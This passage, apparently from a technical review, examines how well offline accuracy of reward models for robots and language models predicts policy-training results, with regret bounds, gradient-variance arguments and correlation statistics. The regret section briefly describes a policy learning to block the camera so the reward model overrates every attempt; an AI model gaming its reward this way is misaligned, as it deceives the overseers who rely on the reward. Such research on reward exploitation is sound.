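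They then trained policies from scratch on two of the unseen tasks, with five seeds each. Policies learned fastest with the third version, two to four times as fast as with a sparse reward. The team had chosen tasks where policies trained with the sparse reward eventually reach nearly 100% success, so the experiment measures learning speed and cannot show whether better-ranked rewards lead to better final policies.

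On a real robot arm, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Robometer also had the higher rank correlation on unseen videos (0.64 against 0.50), so the offline measure again predicted the order of the two reward models. But the reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded and should end, and when to move to the next stage. RoboReward's poor results may come partly from ending attempts too early, which would matter less if a person or a sensor made those decisions.

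### Accuracy for language models

Language-model researchers test reward models on sets of answers of known quality. *RewardBench 2*, published by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues in 2025, mostly tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one good answer out of four. Scores on the benchmark strongly predicted performance in best-of-$N$ selection, where a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well.

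Best-of-$N$ selection closely resembles the benchmark because in both cases the reward model chooses among answers that nobody has optimised against it. It also changes the distribution of answers only modestly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution much further and produce kinds of answers that the original model almost never produced.

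Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model built from a different base model than the policy could train that policy poorly despite a good benchmark score. A ranking by accuracy alone doesn't account for whether the reward model and policy share a base model, so a team choosing from a leaderboard should test candidates on the policy it intends to train.

### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

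*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any given data distribution that covers every possible transition, a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are some data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. The paper proves similar results for training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

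A short calculation shows how the two halves fit together. Suppose the reward model gives one score per attempt, its average absolute error on the test data is $\varepsilon$, and neither the truly best policy nor the policy it leads to produces any attempt more than $K$ times as often as the test data do. The model then misjudges each policy's average reward by at most $K\varepsilon$. In the worst case it underrates the best policy and overrates the other one by that amount, so

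$$\text{regret} \le 2K\varepsilon$$

If a robot blocks the camera in one of 1,000 test attempts and the model overrates that attempt by 4 points, the maximum on a five-point scale, this adds only 0.004 points to the average error. But if a policy learns to block the camera on every attempt, the model's average error for that policy is 4 points.

With RoboReward-8B's error of 0.665, the bound covers the whole 4-point range once $K$ reaches about 3. The model's good results on the real robot therefore don't follow from its accuracy alone. They also depend on which situations it misjudges and whether training makes those situations more common, which is why Luo and colleagues check the average reward of each class of failure before training.

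### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Accuracy can also fail to predict training results when the policy learns too slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training will be slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if the scores rank every answer correctly.

The simplest case has one adjustable parameter for each possible answer $y$, with probabilities $\pi(y)$ given by a softmax. The gradient of the expected reward then has the squared length

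$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \operatorname{Var}_\pi(r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A small variance means a small gradient and so slow improvement.

In an invented example, a policy gives a bad answer 90% of the time, a fair one 5% of the time and an excellent one 5% of the time. One reward model scores these answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks all three pairs correctly, but the standard deviation of its scores is only 0.005. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It ranks one pair incorrectly, but its standard deviation is 0.29, about 60 times as large. The policy would learn to avoid bad answers much sooner with the second model, although with enough training it would favour the fair answer over the excellent one.

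Multiplying the first model's scores by 60 would fix this example, and some algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Rescaling helps less when a reward model gives clearly different scores to answers the policy never produces but nearly equal scores to those it does produce, because rescaling also magnifies the noise in those small differences. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may work poorly for another. This may partly explain the lineage effect, though differences in the kinds of answers each reward model was trained on could also produce it.

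### How much the high correlations establish

A correlation of 0.83 is compatible with these proofs because they concern the worst case, while the experiments tested particular reward models with a limited amount of training. The robot experiments on policy improvement also started from a partly skilled policy, which makes training less likely to lead to behaviour far outside the test data.

A measure's correlation with success also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. If a set includes useless models as well as good ones, almost any sensible measure will correlate with success. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.83 with success across a wide range of models, and the relationship is linear with constant noise. Among models whose accuracies vary only a quarter as much, the correlation would be about 0.35. Someone choosing between the top few models on a benchmark is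 comparing models within a similarly narrow range.

Estimating a correlation from only a few reward models adds further uncertainty. If a correlation of 0.83 came from 12 independent models, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.49 to 0.95. With six models, it would be 0.06 to 0.98. Checkpoints of one model are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate models. About 23 reward models are needed for an 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.83 is above 0.5.

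The policy-training results used as the standard are also noisy, which can make a good measure look bad. With $r$ runs per reward, a measure that predicted each reward's true average success perfectly could correlate with measured success only up to $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2/(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_P^2/r)}$, where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ are again the standard deviations between rewards and between training runs. The fraction under the root is the share of a search winner's lead that is real. With $\sigma_R = 0.20$, $\sigma_P = 0.10$ and one run per reward, the limit is 0.89. If the rewards are more alike and the runs noisier, with $\sigma_R = 0.05$ and $\sigma_P = 0.20$, the limit is 0.24, and ten runs per reward would raise it to 0.62.

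Choosing a measure because it correlates well with training results can also go wrong. Kim and colleagues found that benchmark designs that closely tracked overoptimisation predicted some measures of policy performance less well. A safer way to use a measure that takes little compute is to discard rewards with clearly bad scores and train policies on the rest. Training policies on a few of the discarded rewards as well would show how often this method discards a good one.
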